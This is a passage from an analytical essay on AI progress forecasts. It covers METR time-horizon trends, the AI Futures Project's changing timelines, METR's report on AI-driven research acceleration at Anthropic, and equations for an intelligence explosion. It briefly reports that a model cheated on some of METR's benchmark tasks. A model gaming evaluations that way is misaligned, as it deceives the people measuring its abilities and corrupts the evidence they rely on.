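| Greenblatt, for 2024 | 185 days | 6 h 5 min | 2.0 |
| Greenblatt, for 2025 | 135 days | 9 h 10 min | 1.3 |
| METR, recent models | about 120 days | 11 h 5 min | 1.1 |

The measured result exceeded all four forecasts, though its margin over the highest was small enough to be measurement error. The fastest curve was the best estimate here, but it was no use as an upper bound. A planner who took METR's headline trend as the central case and allowed for a somewhat faster one would have expected far too little progress. All four curves are exponentials, so the choice of which years to fit made a twofold difference even within one family.

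The figures are not strictly comparable because METR changed its tasks in January 2026 and corrected a mistake in its statistical fit in March. The fit had included a penalty term that pulled the estimates away from the best-fitting values. Correcting this lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. The forecasts would miss by more if compared with the older figure. This is also only one result, which is too few to show how often any forecaster's ranges contain the actual outcome.

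Other hold-outs give similar results. One group of researchers measures a separate time horizon for problems that a model must answer without writing out any reasoning. Their median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September 2026, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour.

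The faster-than-exponential family has done better than seemed likely in August 2025. That month, a commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against a published curve of this kind, which predicted an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of the year. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) gives Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 4 hours in early 2026. By that figure, the curve was only a few months early. A steady exponential with a short doubling time could have reached the same point, so this is only weak evidence that doubling times are shrinking.

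### Why the fast tail has become unreadable

To find where a system's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks the system mostly fails as well as tasks it mostly passes. Few tasks in the suite take people longer than 16 hours, and the longest take about 30 hours. Once a system passes most of the long tasks, the crossing point lies beyond the data, so its estimate depends on the assumed shape of the success curve. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable and had already described the suite as nearly saturated in its February 2026 progress report.

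METR's measurements are also weakest for the long tasks that do exist. When it introduced the larger suite, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the other 26 take.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of METR's tasks in June 2026, and its horizon depends heavily on how METR scores those attempts. A forecaster would have to decide whether a successful cheat shows ability before judging whether progress has exceeded the fastest curve.

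Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, a 207-day doubling time gives about 31 hours by 20 November 2026, and a four-month doubling time gives about 63. Even the slower curve has reached the end of the suite by then, so the old tasks can't distinguish the two curves or show whether growth is faster than exponential, since a result of "at least 16 hours" is compatible with all of these.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on that November date, updates METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. The longer tasks extend the scale, but they also raise a question about it.

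### Is a doubling always the same size?

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to do it, so going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They let difficulty follow a flexible curve, the same for every system, that could rise or stay level but never fall.

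The curve was close to straight in most places and nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems however long they take people, so a slight improvement can move a system's horizon from one end of the range to the other. To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results for each group from the other four. Both of their models did better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly those of the GPT-4 era, and the methods give nearly the same results for the strongest systems.

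They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially. When they plotted each system's underlying ability, rescaled, instead of its horizon, the points fell almost exactly on METR's. The rapid growth of recent years is not an effect of the flat stretch.

They do warn that the straight line may not continue for tasks longer than a day. If, say, month-long tasks are no harder than week-long ones, the horizon will jump from one week to one month, and its growth will look faster than exponential even though ability is improving at its usual pace. If they are much harder, the horizon will stall and its growth will look like a sigmoid. Every curve in the ensemble uses the same scale, so they would all share the error, just as Cotra's anchors shared one about algorithmic progress.

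### Much shorter horizons on real work

METR's tasks need answers that a program can mark, and a lot of real work doesn't have them. Naam argued in November 2026 that horizons on real work are far shorter than the curves imply and grow more slowly. He used figures OpenAI and Google had published about their own researchers' use of AI. At 80% success he found a horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's trend, extended through Epoch AI's index of general capability, were 41 times higher than the Google figure and 33 times higher than the OpenAI one.

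Part of the gap comes from how METR measures people. Its timings reflect a generally skilled programmer who is new to the task, and an expert in that exact area might be up to ten times faster. Naam attributes the remaining factor of three or four to the messiness of real work and to a bias in benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks. METR's own update supports this explanation. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Epoch AI likewise found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and cautioned that other work may not have sped up as much.

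His claim about growth is less secure. He says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew dramatically more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we place the tasks at the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, METR's formula gives a rough 50% horizon of 51 minutes in March and 133 minutes in October. That is a doubling about every five months, well within the range of METR's trends. The 80% horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to 16, but these figures lie far outside the data and deserve little weight. AI systems may be getting better at long research tasks about as fast as the benchmark suggests while remaining almost as unreliable on short ones as they were before. In that case,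 the trend would hold at a 50% success rate, and his claim of slower growth would hold at 80%.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published two weeks before Naam's article, also counts against his slower picture. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate is also of progress on a capability index, and a company's models could improve quickly on such an index while still failing many everyday requests.

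Naam's figures matter most to a planner who is preparing for slow progress. The slowest curve discussed here is the plain sigmoid, with a ceiling of about 200 minutes at 50% success. If the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons applied at that ceiling, the 80% horizon would be about 36 minutes. Naam's estimate for real work at OpenAI in October 2026 is less than half of that. Even the slowest curve was therefore too optimistic about the work that OpenAI's researchers actually hand to AI, although new models had exceeded its ceiling on METR's tasks almost a year earlier.

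## AI 2027 and its successors: one team's changing range

The AI Futures Project uses METR's trend in its models of when AI will take over AI research. It published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Scott Alexander, who helped with the scenario, summarizes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. A planner who wanted a fast but serious forecast could well have picked this one. The team has since replaced the models behind it and moved its dates later, then earlier again, so its record shows how far one group's range can shift in a year and a half, and why.

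### Two models of one milestone

Both 2025 models forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder". The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines this as an AI as productive as an AI company's whole coding staff would be if every coder matched the best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies.

The time-horizon-extension model extends the trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete until it reaches a length the forecasters judge sufficient for a superhuman coder, then moves the date earlier to allow for AI speeding up the research. The benchmarks-and-gaps model estimates when AI will match strong human engineers on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks built by METR. It then adds time for each remaining gap between passing the benchmark and replacing a company's programmers, such as the ability to work on large codebases or without quick feedback.

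The two models' medians, 2027 and 2028, are close, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because both models treated AI's help with research the same way. The second model also used time horizons to estimate one of its gaps.

### Why shrinking doubling times set a deadline

Some runs of the time-horizon model used an ordinary exponential. Others used a faster-than-exponential curve, in which doubling times shrink. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes a fraction q of the previous one, then n doublings take

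T × (1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹) = T × (1 − qⁿ) / (1 − q).

When q is below 1, qⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so even infinitely many doublings fit into T/(1 − q) months. If the first doubling takes 5 months and q is 0.9, the limit is 50 months. The starting horizon affects only how many doublings the AI needs to reach a given target, not the limit.

The table uses these illustrative numbers and a target of one month of skilled human work, or about 10,000 minutes.

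| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Wait if each doubling takes 5 months | Wait if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.4 | 47 months | 31 months |
| 1 second | 19.2 | 96 months | 43 months |
| 1 nanosecond | 49.1 | 245 months | 50 months |

A starting horizon almost a trillion times shorter delays the target by only 18 months on the shrinking curve, so drawing the starting horizon from a wide range would hardly widen the range of dates. T and q matter much more (a q of 0.95 doubles the limit to 100 months), but the horizon never stalls if q is below 1.

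### titotal's critique

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of both models, aimed mainly at their equations. titotal thought the argument for shrinking doubling times was weak, and objected that this assumption was largely responsible for the early dates. The models also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up research in the period before the superhuman coder. titotal argued that projecting this assumption backwards gave a history that did not match METR's data.

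Lifland accepted that the model made mistakes in how it treated these speed-ups. That July, he moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033, which the AI Futures Project partly attributes to corrections to the model.

The team still defends the shape of the curve. It argues that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which would make their time horizon infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. This is a reasonable argument that the curve bends upwards at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that each doubling from now on will be shorter by the same fraction. Kokotajlo prefers the version with shrinking doubling times on theoretical grounds, but in December 2025 he doubted that the recent speed-up in METR's trend was a sign of it. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, and he thought a temporary surge in one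 kind of training was a more likely cause.

The choice of equation changed the forecasts in both models. In the 2025 model, with every parameter at its median, the curve with shrinking doubling times gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the exponential gave September 2028. In the model that replaced it, switching to an exponential delayed Kokotajlo's date for the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. But with the recent doubling time of about four months, the exponential gave 2030. The doubling time could therefore undo most of the effect of the equation, if the forecaster's range for it included four months.

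### The model of December 2025

The new model covers both timelines and takeoff with one set of equations and has three stages. The first ends with the automated coder, an AI that can do all of a company's coding. In the second, AI develops "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without needing human researchers. Depending on the inputs, that stage can take months or stall until more computing power is available.

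With median inputs, the new model forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031, 3.25 to 5 years later than the old one. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference from the shrinking curve roughly as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
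| Treating computing power for experiments as an input to progress | 1 year |

The two-year item had two causes. First, the old model left out diminishing returns to research, so if AI doubled the pace of software research, progress stayed twice as fast forever. Second, it overstated how much AI would help early on. For example, if a superhuman coder would make research 16 times faster (an invented number), an AI halfway there in effective compute would already have made it four times faster, because the old model placed the speedup halfway on a logarithmic scale. This was partly a bug and partly an optimistic choice of method.

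About three of the five years therefore came from correcting structural errors in how the model worked or what it left out. Slower measured progress at the 80% success rate accounted for only 0.6 years. Cotra's anchors had all been too late because they shared an assumption. By the team's own account, its 2025 models were both too early for the same kind of reason.

December's new model gives a 9% chance that a superhuman coder arrives before the median date in the old time-horizon model. In April, the old model put that chance at 50%. A planner who used the old median as a central estimate would have been preparing for progress that the same team soon considered unusually fast.

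### Later, then earlier again

The team's own medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which it also calls AGI, moved as follows.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
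| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

The two forecasters stayed three to five years apart, and their large revisions went in the same direction. The forecasters share a model and much of their evidence, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how far both could be wrong.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) explains the move in April. New systems had kept to the faster trend, and both forecasters shortened their estimates of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his forecast forward by up to six months. It rests on his judgment of what the milestone requires, which can't be tested against METR's data.

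In August the team added two other ways to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20x. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. If uplift were only 1.04x, close to the lowest value he considered plausible, it would arrive in spring 2030.

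Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because all three methods gave nearly the same answer. Their agreement deserves some weight, but he chose the inputs for all three methods, which feed into the same larger model. The team also acknowledged that it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views.

### METR's report on Anthropic

The largest correction in December 2025 concerned how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. METR measured something close to this in its report of 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to staff, results from unreleased models, and data on training and computing power.

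METR compared the growth of Anthropic's models before and after October 2025 on the company's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Growth was 1.9 times as fast afterwards (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), close to METR's broader estimate of about 2 times (1.3 to 3). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it considered that share very uncertain. If the share is right, AI alone would have raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

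The result depends on unreleased models. Zvi notes that the released models alone could also be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Anthropic's own estimate for its Haiku 5.5 model, which did not include the newest internal systems, was 1.7 times.

METR said its figure might be too high, partly because the index focuses on tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. But the pace could rise further as AI takes over more of the research.

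In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same factor. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and its framing, among other problems.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. That reason is plausible, though METR's researchers, who saw the data, had doubts about how to interpret the data.

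Even so, the result surprised well-informed people. Zvi reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so the top of his range was the bottom of METR's. Zvi puts the acceleration several months ahead of *AI 2027*, whereas in August the team had judged overall progress to be at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Events can be behind a fast scenario on most measures but ahead of it on the one that drives later progress. METR's finding suggests that early help from AI could be larger than cautious forecasters assumed, although leaving diminishing returns out of the old equations was a mistake at any level of uplift.

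### Model output and the authors' own views

The AI Futures Project publishes its authors' own "all-things-considered" forecasts separately from the model's output. Lifland's adjustments in December 2025 show how much the two can differ.

| Forecast | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, median | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Automated coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
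| Automated coder to superintelligence in under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| The same in under 3 years | 43% | 60% |

He forecast a later automated coder than the model did, mainly because of unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He also forecast a faster takeoff, to allow for the hardware and economic automation that the model omits. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution at both ends. He felt that the automated coder could not be more than five years away, and he gave that intuition some weight because his intuitive forecasts had done well before.

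A planner who takes the fast tail directly from the model would therefore be using a takeoff range that one of the model's authors considers too slow.

### Allowing for every model to be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's rule provides a way to make such adjustments explicit. Suppose that the models give some very fast outcome a 2% chance. The planner thinks there is a 15% chance that all of them are wrong, and would give the outcome a 10% chance in that case. The total is

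0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 10% = 1.7% + 1.5% = 3.2%.

Nearly half of the total comes from the two numbers that no model supplies. If the chance that the models fail is 30% instead of 15%, the total rises to 4.4%. If that chance stays at 15% but the outcome has a 30% chance when the models fail, the total rises to 6.2%.

The 15% could be estimated from the record of earlier models. The AI Futures Project's record suggests that 15% is low for the chance of *some* structural error. The project replaced its April 2025 models within nine months, and in August 2026 it corrected their successor, which had left out the time needed to train a model with newly discovered algorithms. But the rule requires the chance of an error serious enough to make the 2% largely uninformative, and two generations of one team's models are too few to estimate that well.

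Multiplying several models' chances of being wrong is also unsafe. Three models that each have a 40% chance of being wrong have a 6.4% chance of all being wrong if their errors are independent, and a 40% chance if they always fail together. For models that share equations, the chance is somewhere in between, and 15% would be a defensible estimate.

The 10% has to come from reasoning that does not depend on the models. Past cases of rapid technological change and forecasters who do not use these models might help. For timelines, the AI Futures Project also considers a simple revenue trend. Leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1x annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. None of these methods is reliable enough to justify choosing 10% over 5% or 20%, so a planner should try several values.

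We can also use the rule to infer how much an expert already distrusts a model. Lifland raised the chance of a takeoff in under three years from 43% to 60%. If he thought the model had only a 15% chance of being wrong, then even if a fast takeoff were certain in that case, the total would rise only to 52%. To reach 60%, he must give at least 30% weight to the possibility that the model is wrong. That much distrust is easier to understand because he was correcting for known omissions as well as unknown ones.

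### Can the revisions be tested?

Forecasters should change their dates when they learn new things, though newspapers sometimes treat such changes as a sign of failure. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin worked out how much change is too much. Their test uses the probability of one fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2030.

If a forecaster moves from p₀ to p₁, the expected value of p₁ should equal p₀, because anyone who expects to revise upwards should already have done so. It follows that

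E[(p₁ − p₀)²] = p₀(1 − p₀) − E[p₁(1 − p₁)].

The left side is the expected movement, and the right side is the expected fall in uncertainty. Over any number of revisions, the expected total movement cannot exceed the initial uncertainty, p₀(1 − p₀). For a forecaster who starts at 30%, the initial uncertainty is 0.21. If the forecast moves to 60%, back to 30% and up to 60% again, the squared changes add up to 3 × 0.09 = 0.27. One such sequence could be bad luck, but if the average movement over many questions exceeds the average initial uncertainty, the forecaster is overreacting to news.

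The team has published few probabilities that this test can use. Kokotajlo put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 30% in 2018 and 40% in early 2020, a movement of 0.01 against an allowance of 0.21. Between 2021 and July 2022, Lifland raised his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from just over 10% to about 20%, which is also well within the allowance. Each is a single revision made before *AI 2027*, so they can't show whether the later changes were excessive.

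The medians alone don't show how much the probability of arrival by a given date changed. If a median moves from the end of 2028 to 2030, the probability of arrival by the end of 2028 might fall from 50% to 45% or to 20%, depending on how wide the distribution is. Measured by the squared change in probability, the second drop is 36 times as large as the first.

Since January 2026 the team has published full distributions, so a proper test may become possible. But in August it decided its forecasts would assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it. Some of the forecasters had not assumed this before, so a change in the forecasts between April and August may reflect the new assumption as well as new evidence.

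### A policy paper that uses one takeoff length

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses the team's numbers to study how long the United States and China could keep an agreement to pause AI development. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer a country waits before secretly resuming development, the less time it needs to catch up. In Gan's example, a follower needs 12 months to catch a paused leader at the start of the pause and 5.7 months after two years. Detecting cheating in time therefore takes more monitoring as the pause goes on, and after month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating.

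The calculation uses an AI Futures Project example in which AI goes from automating coding to surpassing top experts in 18 months. Gan repeats it with 36 months. The last date at which the agreement can hold barely changes, from month 18.9 to 19.1, partly because Gan refits the model to keep the initial catch-up time at 12 months. The agreement's benefits change more. After a three-year pause by both countries, the chance of catastrophe is 10.3% instead of 2.3%.

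Gan calls 36 months a slow case. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for this stretch had medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. Each forecast therefore puts at least a 50% chance on a takeoff no longer than Gan's baseline, and at least a 10% chance on one longer than 3.6 years. The second run tests a moderately slow takeoff but not the slowest ones in these forecasts.

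The paper reports no results for a takeoff shorter than 18 months, though Gan says that, in an online supplement, changing the length of takeoff hardly affects when the agreement stops holding. But a faster takeoff would also leave governments less time to respond. In Gan's equations, the second half of the rise in capability accounts for three-quarters of the risk in an unrestrained race. It takes about 2.9 months of an 18-month takeoff, but about 1.8 months of a nine-month takeoff, the fastest of the team's medians. A government that needed two months to respond would still have some of that period left in Gan's 18-month baseline, but none in the nine-month case.

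## Equations for an intelligence explosion: how the form sets the tail

Forecasts of a short takeoff rely on the feedback between AI systems and AI research. Several researchers have studied this feedback on its own, using equations simple enough to solve by hand. These equations have so few inputs that a planner can see how much of a fast forecast comes from data and how much from the choice of equation.

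In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and 19 others published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They define an intelligence explosion as a speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research, and Chan and colleagues argue that automating it could add the equivalent of millions more, because companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel. They call their evidence preliminary and mixed, according to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo*, and they don't present an explosion as inevitable.

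### The growth law and its blow-up date

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, set out the equation behind Chan and colleagues' calculations. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × E^λ.

Here b measures how fast ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much research output rises when labour does. Once AI systems do all the research, better software means proportionally more labour, so E is a constant times A. The equation becomes

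dA/dt = c × A^(1+e), with e = λ − b = b(r − 1) and r = λ/b.

The ratio r measures the returns to research as the number of times software doubles in quality when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because each doubling of effort then yields more than enough new AI labour for the next doubling, and slows down if r is below 1. Davidson's 2023 model contains the same kind of feedback.

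When e is positive, A becomes infinite at a date we can calculate. The quantity A^(−e) changes at the rate −e × A^(−e−1) × dA/dt, which equals −ec. That is a constant, so A^(−e) falls in a straight line and reaches zero after a time A₀^(−e)/(ec), where A₀ is the starting value of A. The growth rate at the start, g, is c × A₀^e, so the blow-up date is

T = 1/(e × g).

Chan and colleagues estimate λ at 1.40 and b at 1.01, so r is 1.386 and e is 0.39. If A initially doubles every 4.5 months, g is 0.154 per month and T is 16.7 months. T is measured from when AI has fully automated the research, so it does not give a calendar date.

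They reach a similar figure by adding up doubling times. Each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so nine of them take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. The AI Futures Project's 2025 model uses the same kind of shrinking series. The result also depends slightly on what "4.5 months" means. The blow-up comes after 16.7 months if 4.5 months is the doubling time implied by the rate at the starting moment, and after 19.0 months if the first doubling actually takes 4.5 months.

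Nobody expects infinite progress, and Chan and colleagues treat the point where the equation gives an infinite value as the point where it stops describing the world. Li and colleagues cite a precedent from 1960, when three scientists fitted a curve of this type to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026, but population growth slowed down.

### How the choice of interval sets the fastest date

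Chan and colleagues stress that r is uncertain, and cite one estimate with a 90% credible interval from 0.727 to 2.094. T is 5.9 months at the top of that interval, but at the bottom there is no explosion and the growth rate halves in about two years.

The 5.9-month figure, which a planner might take as the worst case, depends on the choice to report a 90% interval. Li and colleagues fit a log-normal distribution to that interval, and a wider or narrower interval from the same distribution would give a different fastest date.

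| Central interval for r | Top of the interval | Blow-up date at the top |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.53 | 12.1 months |
| 80% | 1.86 | 7.4 months |
| 90% | 2.09 | 5.9 months |
| 95% | 2.32 | 4.9 months |
| 99% | 2.82 | 3.5 months |

The blow-up date also depends on which estimate of r is used. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists published estimates, including the interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which is for computer vision. The researchers who produced that estimate put r for language models at 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. If b and g stay fixed, every value in that range gives an explosion, with dates from 2.9 months to 7.7 years. Another study put r for computer chess at 0.83, with a range of 0.53 to 1.12. Its central estimate gives no explosion, and the earliest date in its range is four and a half years. Reports on Chan and colleagues' paper,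 such as *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (董), give central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research, which correspond to dates from about 7 months to nearly three years.

The fastest of these dates also conflict with the growth theory behind the equation. In the standard version of the theory, λ is at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Chan and colleagues' central estimate of 1.40 is already above that. Raising r to 2.094 while leaving b at 1.01 makes λ 2.1, so doubling the research workforce more than quadruples its output.

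If λ instead cannot exceed 1, then e, which is λ − b, is below 1, and T is longer than 1/g, or 6.5 months, however high r is. With λ at exactly 1, an r of 2.094 gives a blow-up after 12.4 months instead of 5.9. The 6.5-month minimum holds only for this equation and this starting growth rate.

One argument for a higher λ is that better software might make each AI researcher cleverer as well as cheaper to run, so that doubling A would more than double the useful workforce. A planner who relies on the 5.9-month date needs an argument of this kind, and the interval for r doesn't provide one.

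### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

So far only the numbers have changed. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, questions the equation. Economists usually raise A to a power because that is convenient, and with a power law, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this isn't true of growth in general. His main example is

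dA/dt = k × A × log A.

The growth rate is k log A, which rises with A, so growth is faster than exponential. The rate rises slowly, because each doubling of A adds only a fixed amount to log A. The nth doubling therefore takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinite time. Under the power law, the doubling times add up to a finite total.

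Ord thinks growth like this could happen if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, for instance because they learn a little from each other's work. He admits that the equation would matter little if progress were continuous, since slightly stronger or weaker returns would give a different kind of growth. His stronger argument is that progress comes in steps.

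An AI system has to design, train and deploy its successor before the successor can do any research. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time. If it can never fall below some minimum, such as a week, only finitely many trips fit into any finite period. Each trip adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite at the end of the period, however large the steps are. This holds even if every trip squares A, which would make growth extraordinarily fast.

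Progress reaches a vertical asymptote only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period. Ord gives a toy example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve, so each doubling of chip speed halves the time needed for the next. If the first doubling takes two years, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

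Li and colleagues reached the same result by adding a deployment delay to Chan and colleagues' equation. Any fixed delay, however short, removes the blow-up. With a three-month delay and r at 1.386, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. They note that their proof does not cover a system that also has some instantaneous feedback.

Ord thinks real generation times are very unlikely to fall close to zero. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software that manages its own prompts and tools, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better training methods take months, and new chip-making technology can take decades. He suggests that growth might speed up while generation times fall, become a very fast exponential when they reach their minimum, and then level off.

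None of this makes an intelligence explosion safe. If AI made research ten times faster and it never sped up again, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade did before.

Ord also gives a reason why these models could be too slow. In most of them, A measures how efficiently AI systems use computing power, so progress means more copies of the same AI researcher. AI developers can also make the researchers more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that worked better. He therefore calls an efficiency model "something of a lower bound" on what might happen. If he is right, even the fastest efficiency model could be too slow.

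### When ideas arrive at random

Chan and colleagues' equation gives a single date for each set of inputs. Li and colleagues kept the feedback but modeled progress as a series of separate ideas. The wait for each idea is random but gets shorter on average as A grows, and every idea multiplies A by the same factor. Li and colleagues held r, b and the starting growth rate fixed and varied only the size of that factor.

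| Effect of each idea on A | Average blow-up date | 5th to 95th percentile | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | About 1 in 8 trillion |
| Raises it by 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubles it | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Multiplies it by ten | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

In this model, an explosion by any date after the start has some probability, because all the waits could happen to be short. If a forecaster runs the model a thousand times, a longer simulation will probably produce an even faster run than the fastest of that thousand. The chance of a very early date depends on the size of the ideas. If progress consists of many small ideas, short and long waits average out, and very early dates are practically impossible. If it depends on a few breakthroughs, an explosion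 within a year is a serious possibility. Li and colleagues say that nothing in the data corresponds directly to the size of an idea.

If each idea doubles A, a planner whose response takes twelve months has to begin while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months to have a 95% chance of being ready. The example starts at 4.5 months, so even a response begun on the first day has less than a 95% chance of being ready.

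The slow tail comes instead from values of r just above 1, where e is just above zero and T, which is 1/(e × g), becomes very long. If r could plausibly lie anywhere around 1, the chance that e is positive but smaller than some tiny value is proportional to that value. For large t, the chance of waiting longer than t is therefore proportional to 1/t, so doubling the wait only halves the chance. A tail this heavy makes the average wait infinite, even if r is certain to be above 1.

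With the log-normal distribution for r, there is a 74% chance that r exceeds 1. If it does, the median wait for an explosion is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4% chance of waiting more than ten. Adding the cases where r is too low for any explosion gives about a 31% chance of no explosion within ten years of full automation.

Li and colleagues warn that their numbers are "not empirical forecasts of AI development." The model assumes that ideas arrive independently, that they always help, and that the same returns apply forever. It also leaves out limits on computing power and data. It is most useful for showing which assumptions produce each tail.

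### Six uncertain inputs

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, doubts that more copies of an AI researcher can make up for a lack of ability. The usual equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than a leading scientist in the field. If that is wrong, an efficiency model is not a lower bound, because it can predict an explosion where a shortage of human ability would prevent one. Ord's remark concerns models in which AI can already do research as well as people, so the disagreement is mostly about the period before AI reaches that level.

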